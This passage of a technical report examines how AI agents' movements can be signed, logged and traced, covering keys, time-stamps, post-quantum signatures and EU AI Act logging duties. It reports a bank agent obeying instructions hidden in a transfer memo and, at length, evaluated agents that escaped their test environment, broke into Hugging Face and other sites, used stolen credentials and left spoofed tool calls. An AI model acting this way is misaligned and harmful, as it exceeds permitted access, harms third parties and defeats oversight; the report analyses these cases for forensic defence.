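The measurement covers the software as it loaded, but a language-model agent's behaviour depends heavily on the text it reads afterwards, so an attacker may not need to touch the hardware or the program. *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026), a set of conference slides, mentions a case from June in which an AI agent at the Dutch bank Bunq followed instructions hidden in the memo field of a one-cent transfer.

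If that agent had been running in a protected area, the attestation would have been the same before and after it read the memo, because the correct program was running on a genuine processor with the approved model. A TRACE record could help afterwards if the operator had kept the transcript, since an investigator could match the transcript to the hash and find the memo among the tool results. The record could also show whether a spending limit was in force. A limit that the software enforces outside the model might have blocked a payment whatever the memo said.

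## How signing keys are issued, revoked and replaced

A signed record is trustworthy only if the private key used to sign it is secret, and an agent cannot hide a key from the owner of an ordinary host. Encrypting the key doesn't help, because the agent would also have to carry the means of decrypting it.

In 1998 Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin suggested a partial way to protect the owner's key, in which the agent carries a signing function that works only within limits the owner has set. In a version that Panayiotis Kotzanikolaou and colleagues published in 2000, the owner signs limits in advance, such as two seats for at most $300. An airline can combine the signed limits with its offer to produce a signed order without having the owner's key. If the airline makes an order for 100 seats, anyone who checks it will see that it exceeds the limits. This method suits purchase orders better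 than movement records, because the owner can't know in advance where or when a free-roaming agent will arrive.

### Four places to keep the key

The alternative is to keep the key somewhere else. Each choice gives a different party the power to forge:

| Who holds the key | Who can forge | What limits the forger |
|---|---|---|
| the agent, in ordinary memory | every host it visits, then or later | nothing, until somebody revokes the key |
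| the host | the host's owner, in that host's name only | the signatures of neighbouring hosts |
| the operator's key service | the operator, at any time; a host, while the agent is there | for a host, the service's rules and its list of requests |
| protected hardware | anyone who extracts the key or subverts the approved software | the difficulty of doing either |

With a key service, the agent at host B sends the service a record to sign and a token that authorizes the request. B can read the token and send requests of its own. But B never gets the key, so it can't forge records after the operator cancels the token. The service should require the whole record, not just its hash, so that it can reject a departure from B if the agent's last record places it at host C.

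The host's own key is usually the best choice for signing arrival and departure records, because the host is making the statement and should answer for it. The agent's own key is mainly useful for showing that two records concern the same agent.

### Certificates and short-lived credentials

A public key is just a number, so an auditor needs evidence of whose it is. Agents can have certificates for this, as websites do, each valid between two dates. A root authority signs the operator's certificate, and the operator signs one for each agent. The auditor follows this chain from the record up to a root certificate that the auditor already trusts.

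Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. An API key is a kind of password that the service also knows. A log entry made with a shared key can't show which agent acted or rule out that the service wrote the entry itself.

The most mature system for giving running software its own identity is SPIFFE, which large companies already use for ordinary programs. In SPIRE, the software that usually implements it, an agent's harness gets its certificate like this:

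1. The harness asks a SPIRE process on the same machine for an identity.
2. That process asks the operating system about the harness, for example which user started it and from which container image.
3. It compares the answers with a list that the operator has drawn up.
4. If they match, the SPIRE server signs a certificate for a name such as spiffe://a.example/booking-agent.
5. SPIRE replaces the certificate, with a new key, well before it expires. By default it lasts an hour.

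An IETF working group called WIMSE is extending this kind of identity to programs that work across several systems. Its drafts tie each credential to a private key and have the program sign its requests, so that someone who steals the credential alone can't use it. Neither approach covers what the program does after it receives the credential, and a hijacked agent still gets its certificate if it is running in the right container.

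A one-hour certificate lifetime is sensible for connecting to a bank, because a stolen key soon stops working. It protects records much less, because a thief can still sign with the expired key and backdate a record to the hour when the certificate was valid. An auditor who reads the record a year later therefore needs separate evidence of when it was signed, as well as an archived copy of the certificate.

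### One key for how many agents?

An operator has to decide how many agents share a key:

| One key for each | What a signature identifies | Tracing | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| model | any agent that uses the model | cannot find the operator or the trip | good, because the agent is one of a crowd |
| deployment | one operator's booking agent, in any of its copies | finds the operator but not the copy | anyone can link the visits of all the copies |
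| instance | one running copy | follows that copy from host to host | hosts that compare records can do the same |
| hop | one copy during one stay | needs a list of which keys belong together | hosts cannot link the visits by key |

A narrower key also limits the damage from a theft. A stolen model key casts doubt on the records of everybody who uses the model, while a stolen hop key affects a single stay. Narrower keys require more certificates, however. An operator with 10,000 instances and hourly certificates has to issue at least 240,000 a day. A machine can easily issue that many, but an auditor then has a lot to archive.

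The best default seems to be one key per instance, under a certificate that names the operator. This distinguishes clones, as long as each copy makes its own key, and lets an auditor hold the operator responsible. A separate key for each hop makes sense where the route itself is sensitive, as with Flanagan's traveller who has a medical condition and a secret job interview. But an agent can also use new keys to hide a bad history, so somebody has to be able to link them. The issuer can include in each certificate an instance number encrypted so that only an auditor can read it, though the issuer will still know about every hop.

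There is no official answer yet on how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) asked the public how to do this, whether an agent's identity should last for one task or be permanent, and whether it should be tied to hardware. The paper outlines a planned NIST project on agents inside companies. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later, although strangers need movement records most for those agents.

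### Whose root certificates to accept

If A, B and C belong to different companies, each may have its own root certificate, and C has to decide whether to accept A's. Web browsers make this decision for websites by checking a list of approved authorities, but no such list exists for agents.

*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), an individual draft addressed to the WIMSE group, separates getting a company's root certificate from knowing that it really belongs to that company. Getting the certificate is easy to automate, for example if the company publishes it at a standard web address. Knowing whose it is requires an initial act of trust that no protocol can remove. A certificate fetched from a.example shows at most that whoever controls a.example published it, which does little to help someone identify which company to sue.

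Companies can exchange roots in pairs, which SPIFFE supports, but connecting 100 companies this way would take 4,950 exchanges. A shared industry authority needs only 100 enrolments, though every member depends on that one organisation's honesty and security. Under either arrangement, C should accept A's root only for names that belong to A. Otherwise C would accept certificates that A issued for B's agents.

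C also has to learn which certificates A has revoked. Reece would have C keep a local copy of A's revocation data, with a limit on its age. Reece points out that asking A about every certificate when an agent arrives would slow the agent down, fail whenever A is offline, and tell A each time where its agent is working. If the age limit is 24 hours and A revokes a stolen key just after C updates its copy, C may keep admitting the thief for almost a day. Once the copy is older than the limit, C should refuse the agent.

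Replacing keys is easier after the first contact. Reece suggests that a company keep a hash-chained history of its keys, with signatures that carry trust from each key to the next. C then has to establish that the chain belongs to A only once.

The simplest way to replace a key is to have the old key sign the new one. This works for planned changes but is dangerous after a theft, because the thief can sign a replacement too. To prevent this, Samuel Smith's key-management design KERI has the owner publish the hash of the next public key in advance. The matching private key stays offline, so someone who steals only the current key can't replace it. The "did:key" identifiers in Passage markers don't allow key replacement, so an agent that has to change its key appears in the markers as a different agent.

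### A stolen key and a backdated record

Suppose that B has a certificate for the whole of 2026, and this happens:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 February | B signs a true record that agent X arrived |
| 10 March | a thief copies B's private key |
| 2 June | B discovers the theft and revokes the certificate |
| 20 June | the thief signs a false record that agent Y arrived at B on 14 February |

In July an auditor receives both records. Both have valid signatures and dates from before the theft. Rejecting everything signed with B's key would discard the true record, while accepting everything dated before the revocation would admit the false one. It doesn't help if B works out and publishes the exact day of the theft, because the thief could write any date and chose one in February. The auditor knows from the revocation to stop trusting the key, but nothing in the signatures shows which were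 made before the theft and which after.

A trusted time-stamp supplies the missing evidence. B sends the hash of a signed record to an independent time-stamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the two together. The authority never sees the record. If B did this on 9 February, the true record has a stamp from that day. The thief can get a stamp for the false record too, but not one earlier than 20 June. The auditor can accept records with stamps from before 10 March and reject the rest.

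Between 10 March and 2 June, both B and the thief could sign records and get them stamped, so records from those 12 weeks need other support, such as a matching record from another host. Some true records will lack that support and be lost as evidence. If B can't tell when the theft happened, the doubtful period starts at the last moment when B can show the key was safe.

An entry in a transparency log works the same way if independent witnesses date their signatures on the tree head. B can reduce the number of stamps it needs by putting an hour's records into a Merkle tree and getting one stamp for the root. The hash chain also makes forgery harder, because to insert B into a journey that went from A to C, the thief would also need new signatures from A and C. A launch record is easier to forge, because no earlier record has to match it.

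Time-stamps also make it harder for B to disown its own record by falsely claiming that somebody stole its key. To disown the record of 9 February, B would have to claim that the theft happened before that date, which would cast doubt on everything it signed afterwards. The time-stamping authority might also lie or lose its key, so important records should have stamps from two authorities.

### Keys that cannot sign the past

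Another defence is to make sure that the thief finds only a recent key. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described this for computer logs in 1997, the year in which Yee proposed similar codes for agents' results. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey built a complete logging protocol on the idea in 1998. At the end of each period, the machine calculates a new secret from the old one and then erases the old one:

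Kᵢ₊₁ = Hash( Kᵢ )

Suppose B changes its secret every night and gives the auditor a copy of the first one. Over three days:

| Day | Secret on B | How B gets it | What B has erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | K₁ | chosen at random | nothing |
| Tuesday | K₂ | Hash( K₁ ) | K₁ |
| Wednesday | K₃ | Hash( K₂ ) | K₁ and K₂ |

B uses each day's secret to compute a code over that day's records. A thief who breaks in on Wednesday finds K₃ and can hash it to get K₄ and every later secret, so the thief can forge B's records from Wednesday onwards. But to forge a record for Monday, the thief would need K₁ and would have to reverse the hash twice to get it. The auditor starts from K₁, recalculates the other secrets and checks all the codes.

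An auditor who holds K₁ can also forge all the codes, so they won't convince a court or anyone else who doubts the auditor. In 1999 Bellare and Sara Miner designed a true signature scheme with the same property, whose public key never changes. The private key changes by squaring:

Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ² mod N

Here N is the product of two large primes, which the signer erases after setting up the scheme, and "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. With the tiny value N = 47 × 59 = 2773 and a first key of 121, three periods look like this:

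- S₁ = 121
- S₂ = 121² mod 2773 = 776
- S₃ = 776² mod 2773 = 435

Squaring once more gives 661, the public value that checkers use throughout. A thief who steals 435 can calculate 661, but that is already public. To get back to 776, the thief would have to find a square root modulo N, which is as hard as finding N's two primes. Finding the primes is trivial for 2773 but beyond any current computer for a number with many hundreds of digits. The real scheme uses many values like 776 side by side.

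A host can get much the same protection from ordinary keys. It makes 365 key pairs, publishes the Merkle root of the public keys with a date for each, and erases each private key at the end of its day. The thief still gets the keys for the rest of the year, so B has to revoke those.

All these methods depend on B erasing its old keys. A backup or a saved virtual machine from Monday still contains K₁. B's owner can also keep the old keys on purpose and write records dated Monday at any later time. Forward-secure keys therefore protect an honest host from thieves, but an auditor needs time-stamps or log entries from somebody else to guard against a dishonest host.

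### When the algorithm itself weakens

Most protocols for agent records use Ed25519 or P-256 signatures. Both rely on elliptic curves, which make it easy to calculate a public key from a private key but impractical to derive the private key from the public key. A large quantum computer could do the latter with an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994. In slides on NIST's plans, Regenscheid (2026) lists both families of signature among the vulnerable standards. Hash functions such as SHA-256 are much less vulnerable, so the links of a hash chain should outlast the signatures on it.

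Someone with such a machine in 2040 could take B's public key from an old certificate, calculate the private key and sign a record dated 2026. This is the same backdating problem, but it affects every elliptic-curve key at once, including keys that were never lost or revoked.

An archive can protect old records if it acts before the algorithm fails. The IETF standardised a method for this, the Evidence Record Syntax, in 2007. For a record from 2026 it might go like this:

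1. In 2026 B signs the record with P-256, and a time-stamping authority stamps it, also with P-256.
2. In 2029 the archive gathers the record, its signature, the certificates, the revocation data and the old stamp. It gets a new stamp over all of them, made with a quantum-resistant signature.
3. If that signature algorithm starts to look weak in 2045, the archive has the old stamp stamped again with a better one.
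4. If the hash function starts to look weak, the archive has to hash all the original data again with a new function before getting the stamp.

In 2040 the forger can imitate everything from step 1 except the 2029 stamp. Stamping the archive only after the break doesn't help, because forged records could then get the new stamp as easily as true ones. Stamping takes little work, since one stamp on a Merkle root can cover a million records, and the proof for each record takes up at most 640 bytes with SHA-256.

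### Signature sizes and a million records

NIST's two main quantum-resistant signature standards, both from 2024, are ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. Both produce much longer signatures than elliptic curves do. The last column assumes that the other fields of a movement record take up 500 bytes:

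| Algorithm | One signature | A million signatures | A million records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 or P-256 | 64 bytes | 0.06 GB | 0.56 GB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 2.42 GB | 2.92 GB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 3.31 GB | 3.81 GB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | 4.63 GB | 5.13 GB |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | 7.86 GB | 8.36 GB |
| SLH-DSA-128f | 17,088 bytes | 17.09 GB | 17.59 GB |

The "s" version of SLH-DSA produces smaller signatures, while the "f" version signs faster. Even the largest total fits on a cheap memory stick, so a log keeper does not need to stay with elliptic curves to save storage. Signature size matters more for an agent that carries its own history, because the agent has to send every signature again at each hop. The signatures on 100 records take up 6.4 kilobytes with Ed25519 and about 463 kilobytes with ML-DSA-87.

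ML-DSA-44 also makes certificates larger, since each contains a 1,312-byte public key and the issuer's 2,420-byte signature. If each of the million records had its own certificate, as might happen with a new key for every hop, the certificates would add at least 3.7 gigabytes.

### Official advice in December 2026

In October 2026 NIST published its final plan for replacing the older algorithms, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). NIST will deprecate elliptic-curve and RSA keys of every approved size after 2030, meaning that people may still use them but accept some risk, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives 2035 as the last year NIST's standards will allow them. The US government has earlier deadlines for its own most important systems,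 including a switch to quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031, SecurityWeek reports. New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

On 30 November Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the type of lattice problem behind ML-DSA. The same day, a panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack is nowhere near breaking the standard (CIRG, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking ML-DSA-44, the smallest version. The attack matters because it shows that security grows more slowly than expected as one kind of lattice gets bigger. ML-DSA reaches its higher security levels by adding more components of a fixed size instead. Still, the panel expects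 the attack to improve. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) also concludes that the results do not break lattice cryptography, and on 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards.

None of this is a reason to wait because, as CIRG points out, breaking the existing systems would take a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack needs. The panel advises people to choose the highest security level their application can support, combine algorithms based on different mathematics, and design systems so that they can replace any one algorithm quickly.

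For movement records, this suggests signing each record with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA-87, which together take 4,691 bytes. Checkers must require both signatures, since otherwise a forger only needs to break the weaker algorithm. SLH-DSA suits the time-stamps and tree heads better, because they have to last longest and there are few of them. One SLH-DSA-128s signature an hour takes up about 69 megabytes a year. The record should also name its algorithms in a field that the signatures cover, so that a later version can change them without causing errors in old checkers.

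Hardware is harder to fix. On 2 December the NSA (2026) warned of recent discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems now in use, but did not name the systems. It urged buyers to prioritize quantum-resistant hardware roots of trust, the built-in keys on which a device's other security depends, because owners may be unable to update them later. Current Intel and AMD server processors sign their attestations with elliptic curves. An archive can protect an attestation from 2026 with a new time-stamp, but once a quantum computer can recover attestation keys, nobody can rely on new attestations from a host with one of these processors until the processor is replaced.

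## Agents that sign nothing: tracing the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Careful key management does not help with an agent that never signs anything. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Investigators had to trace them without movement records.

### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

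When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it, it already knew in detail what the intruder had done. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff used a language model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and within hours they had a timeline, a list of the credentials involved, and a way to separate real damage from decoys. The safety filters of commercial models had blocked this work because the log was full of real attack commands, so the staff used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

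But Hugging Face did not know who was responsible. It could not even tell whether the intruder was using a company's hosted model or an open-weight one.

The developer Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, sets out how the answer emerged:

- On 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether it was affected.
- On 19 July, OpenAI found a compromise of its own systems and began revoking credentials.
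- On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some Hugging Face credentials that had turned up in its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, gives the same dates for the discovery and the link, and adds that OpenAI went public on 21 July. The date of first contact between the two companies is less certain. Security Affairs' *Reuters*, quoting the news agency's July report, dates their first discussion of the breach to on or around 20 July, nine days after it began.

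The agents were identified because the same credentials appeared in OpenAI's investigation and on Hugging Face's list of revoked credentials, much as the same state hash should appear in a departure record and an arrival record. Nobody had planned this match, and it was discovered only because OpenAI asked for help with something else.

### What the investigators had to work with

OpenAI asked the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse the incident. Muncaster (2026), in the Infosecurity Magazine article *OpenAI*, reports that METR counted 1,206 agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

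The analysis relied mainly on OpenAI's transcripts of what the agents did and on a saved copy of their messages. *The agents used better integrity primitives*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the weaknesses of this evidence. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so METR estimated the times, and it could check its method against only 20 timestamps that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were missing small parts, and 96 contained spoofed tool calls. METR estimated it had a little over 90% of the agents' message activity.

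OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. That is some reassurance against deliberate omissions, but OpenAI was under investigation, supplied the evidence, and was the only party that could vouch for its completeness. Cross reports that OpenAI did bring in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the incident.

A signed hash chain would have settled some of these doubts. If OpenAI's systems had sent a hash of the transcripts to an independent time-stamping service every hour, METR could have placed each action within about an hour and detected later edits. The spoofed tool calls would still have been in the transcripts, with valid time-stamps.

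### The activity in May

OpenAI also asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

In September, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found related activity from 13 May. He told Reuters that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to probe the company's servers. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), which carried the Reuters story, OpenAI's August report had mentioned the theft of one user's credential to open a biology-related file. Researchers thought the probing went beyond what the report described.

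OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event in its report and had privately notified Hugging Face about the activity that Wiedermann-Moeller flagged. Its spokesperson said the company would share what it learned as its review continued. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers found evidence that the probing had led to a breach or was part of the July attack. Wiedermann-Moeller argued that catching the probing in May could have prevented the July attack. That is possible, but depends on what OpenAI would have done about the warning.

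The attribution to OpenAI rests partly on a resemblance to earlier behaviour. Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne said the behaviour matched what was already known of these agents "to a tee", and Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, agreed. Such a judgement can be sound when experts have plenty of earlier activity to compare, but another attacker could imitate the pattern, and a match cannot identify a particular agent.

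In another case, OpenAI's staff also learned what their agents had done only after outsiders found it. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the staff did not know of the agents' role in an attack on RubyGems, a repository of software packages, until the Nightingale Collective had discovered it. The same group later traced agents to at least 12 more websites, though *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes those agents only as "seemingly built by OpenAI". A developer can have better records than anyone else and still miss what its agents did, just as Cloudflare missed the false certificates that had been in public logs for months.

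### A thought experiment: what signed records would have added

Suppose that in July 2026 OpenAI, Hugging Face and the cloud companies had all been using the records that researchers have proposed, and that the agents had behaved in the same way. This is speculation, but it shows which records depend on an agent's co-operation.

**Launch records** would have existed, because OpenAI's systems start the agents and could sign for each one. They would not have helped Hugging Face at first, since the intruder gave no agent identifier to look up. If developers had published their launch records, Hugging Face could have listed the companies running large numbers of agents that weekend. But a developer is unlikely to publish details of tests on a secret research model. The records would have been more useful to METR, which could have used the signed start times to help date the transcripts.

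**Departure records** would have misled an auditor. OpenAI did not intend to send these agents anywhere, so its machines would have signed a launch and a termination for each agent, with nothing in between. Because every signature would have been valid and the chain would have had no gaps, the auditor would have concluded that the agents never left. A marker that the agent signs itself, as in the Passage Protocol, would have existed only if the agent chose to make one.

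**Receipts**, which the service signs and the token's owner can read, would have gone to the wrong person whenever an agent used a stolen token. Even so, the two account holders in May might have noticed receipts for things they had not done and warned Hugging Face four months before anybody found the activity, though they would not have known whom to blame. An intruder who gets in through a flaw in a service may also never trigger the code that writes receipts.

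**Attested hosts** would have helped little in the search, because a machine that started correctly can still pass the check while an intruder misuses it. A valid attestation would also have identified the software on a machine but not the company whose agents were giving the machine instructions.

**A public log** of agents' identities would not have helped either, because the intruder did not present an identity. But a log could have shortened the search if Hugging Face had used it on 16 July to publish a hash of every credential it had revoked. OpenAI and other developers could then have hashed the credentials in their own agents' transcripts and looked for a match. Credentials are long random strings, so outsiders could not have recovered them from the hashes by guessing, the way they can recover prices or account numbers.

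This would have replaced the accidental discovery of 20 July with a routine check and saved up to four days. It requires no signature from the agent, but developers would have to keep complete transcripts and search them even when they have no reason to suspect their own agents.

### When the record names a victim

Stolen credentials cause a more serious problem than missing records. Suppose an agent steals a user's token and presents it to a host. The host finds the token valid and signs a record that the user's agent arrived at 14:00. The auditor can verify who signed the record, that nobody has altered it, and when it entered a public log, and no record is missing from the chain. But the record wrongly attributes the arrival to the user, because the agent belonged to someone else.

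The signature makes this mistake harder to correct, because people trust a signed record more than an ordinary log entry. The user is even worse off if the thief took a private signing key, because the false record then carries the user's own signature.

Several parties were at risk of this in 2026. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that its agents used other third parties' publicly exposed credentials to further the attack. One victim was a customer of Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed to Axios that the intruder had hacked the customer's assets (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). An investigator who traced suspicious traffic to that account and asked Modal who held it would have been given the name of another victim.

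Tokens tied to a private key, as in the WIMSE drafts, reduce the risk but do not stop an intruder who controls the machine that uses the key.

A host can also record what it observed, such as "A request with this token came from this network address at 14:00", rather than what it concluded, such as "This user's agent arrived at 14:00". The observation is less convenient for an auditor, but unlike the conclusion, it remains true if somebody stole the token.

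### Tracing an agent that does not co-operate

Investigators have to rely on records that other parties make for their own purposes, whether or not the agent signs anything:

| Record | Who has it | What it can show | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| network records | the service under attack | the address and time of each connection | the address may belong to a cloud company or a hacked machine |
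| account records | the service under attack | which account and credential the agent used | the agent may have stolen the credential |
| customer records | the cloud company | who rented the machine and how they paid | the customer may be another victim |
| transcripts | the agent's developer | which agent acted, on what task, and what it wrote | the developer may withhold them or fail to search them |

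An investigator usually works down this list. The network records lead to a cloud company, and the cloud company's records lead to a customer. If that customer is also a victim, the investigator has to start again with the customer's network and account records. Each step depends on another organisation having kept its records long enough and sharing them, either willingly or under a court order.

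Only the transcripts can connect an action to a particular agent and the task it was given. After the July incident, Hugging Face had to ask OpenAI for them. Ticong (2026) reports in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, made the request publicly on X while OpenAI was still preparing its technical report. Hegel argued more generally that leading AI developers should release more data when their agents affect other organisations' systems.

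This case was also easier to trace than some future ones will be, because OpenAI ran the model and kept transcripts. If the attacker had run an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face at first thought possible, no outside developer would have had a transcript. Investigators could then have traced the intrusion only to whoever rented the machines or the internet connection, and that person might have used a false name.

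### Whether a missing signature is a warning

Signed records might still help against agents that sign nothing. If honest agents routinely carry them, an agent without them stands out, and a service can refuse it or watch it more closely. How well this works depends on how many honest agents sign.

Suppose a service receives a million honest requests a day and 100 malicious ones, and that none of the malicious requests is signed. These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them:

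| Honest requests that are signed | Honest requests without a signature | Chance that an unsigned request is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,001 |
| 1% | 990,000 | 1 in 9,901 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 1 in 5,001 |
| 90% | 100,000 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 1 in 101 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |

A missing signature helps a service find malicious requests only when nearly all honest requests are signed. When only 1% are signed, the service learns almost nothing from a missing signature. Even at 90%, a service that investigated unsigned requests would check about a thousand innocent ones for each malicious one.

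In general, if a share s of honest requests and a share m of malicious ones have valid signatures, a missing signature multiplies the odds that a request is malicious by:

(1 − m) / (1 − s)

Stolen credentials raise m. If half of the malicious requests carry a stolen but valid signature, the multiplier at 99% adoption falls from 100 to 50. The service is also less likely to look for that half, because those requests are now among the signed ones.

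Most of the formats for signed agent records are still drafts or have few users, so a public website in 2026 is near the top of the table. Many of its visitors are also ordinary scripts or people using browsers, and these have no agent path to sign. Refusing every unsigned visitor would do far more harm than good. The site could instead let unsigned visitors read public pages but require a signature before they upload files or run code, which would limit the damage an unsigned intruder could do.

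The argument is much stronger inside a network that one organisation controls. A developer that tests agents can require every outgoing connection to carry a signature from the system that launched the agent, and can block and report any connection that lacks one. Nearly all legitimate traffic would be signed, so a single unsigned connection would be worth investigating at once. The signing system would have to be out of the agents' reach, since an agent with access to it could sign its own connections and make them look like all the others.

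## What law and public policy ask agents' logs to contain

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require companies to log what some AI systems do. It does not require anyone to sign those logs or to record where an agent has been. In July 2026 the EU postponed the logging requirement to December 2027 at the earliest.

### What the AI Act requires

The duties cover only "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that count as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing a person's credit. AI can also be high-risk if a product relies on it for safety and the product is covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts. An agent that screens job applications would normally have to keep logs, but one that only books flights would not, so these duties would not help the traveller who ends up with the wrong ticket.

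| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name | build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | the provider | keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | the deployer, which uses the system | keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs to help people spot risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it after its release. It sets minimum contents only for the logs of systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. A guide from aai-institute points out that the Act does not specify what data other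 systems must record.

The retention rules in activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26* are nearly identical. Both require logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, though other laws, especially data protection law, can change that period. A six-month log would still have covered the May 2026 probing of Hugging Face when an outsider found it in September, but many intrusions stay hidden for longer.

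None of the three articles mentions signatures or hashes, or requires a record of movement between systems. A deployer could apparently comply by keeping an editable text file, although a regulator might argue that such a file doesn't make the system traceable enough.

The limit to logs "under their control" also matters for agents that use other companies' services. If a hiring agent searches a job site and writes to applicants through an outside mail service, Article 26 requires the employer to keep the agent's own logs, but not to obtain matching records from the job site or the mail service. An auditor would need those records to check whether the agent's logs are complete.

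### When the duties start

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also gives the new dates. The dates moved mainly because the technical standards that companies need were late. According to the Commission, the European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline.

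The amendment did not change the wording of the three logging articles, but it affects how many systems they will cover. The Commission can limit Articles 12 and 19 for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products those are.

Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on sale, so a company that releases a hiring agent in November 2027 could go on selling identical copies for years without the required logs. If replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change, few agents will stay exempt for long, because developers update them so often. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

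The amendment mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the organisations that assess high-risk systems, but this adds no logging duty. Investigators benefit more from a new power that lets the EU's AI Office order companies to retain data and documents for the systems it supervises. Such an order could preserve a log beyond six months if the office acts in time.

### A log format written for the Act

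The Agent Audit Trail draft by Sharif goes much further than the Act. The August 2026 version has 12 mandatory fields:

| Fields | Purpose |
|---|---|
| record ID, session ID | identify the record and the period of work it belongs to |
| agent ID, agent version | identify the agent and its software |
| timestamp, record phase | give the time of the event, and whether the record came before, during or after it |
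| action type, action detail, outcome | describe the event and its result |
| trust level | show how well others have verified the agent's identity, from L0 to L4 |
| parent record ID, previous hash | link the record to the one before |

Sharif added the record phase after developers pointed out that a log written afterwards can't show that a check came before the action. A high-risk agent that makes a payment must now have one record of the approval before it pays and another of the result. However, the phase is only a label, and whoever writes the record can falsify it. An independent time-stamp on the approval, compared with the bank's record of the payment, would be better evidence. The time-stamp is optional and takes 50 to 200 milliseconds.

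Signatures are optional too. In Sharif's sample log, a gateway writes six records for a £500 transfer and signs none of them. Sharif estimates that a signature takes only one or two milliseconds, so speed is a poor reason to omit it. At trust level L2 and above, the draft recommends that a component separate from the agent write the records and sign them with its own key. It also recommends a second, append-only copy of the log, controlled by someone other than the agent's operator. Both are good advice, but an operator can follow the format without doing either.

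The delegation record is the most useful part for work that crosses organisations. It identifies the agent that receives a task and can list limits on what that agent may do. In the flight example, the user's agent could record that it passed the booking to the agency's agent with a $300 limit.

The format is much less suited to an agent that moves. It has no departure or arrival event and no field for the host, so a move from A to B would have to appear as the end of one session and the start of another. Because the first record of every session must have an empty "previous hash" field, a trip from A to B to C would produce three separate chains, and someone could delete B's without breaking the other two. The path histories of the 1990s, by contrast, linked each host's entry to the one before. Companies could agree to copy the final hash of one session into the first record of the next,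 since the format allows extra details, but the draft doesn't require this.

The draft is also unreliable as a guide to the Act. It gives August 2026 as the starting date, although the EU had published the postponement almost four weeks before the draft appeared. It says Article 12 requires logs to conform to recognised standards, but the article contains no such requirement. Its compliance checklist applies the minimum contents for biometric systems to every high-risk system, and lists the agent's ID and model name against the requirement to record which database was searched. The listing of Sharif's first version shows that the draft is an individual proposal without IETF endorsement. Using the format would not by itself prove compliance.

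### Proposals to make agents traceable

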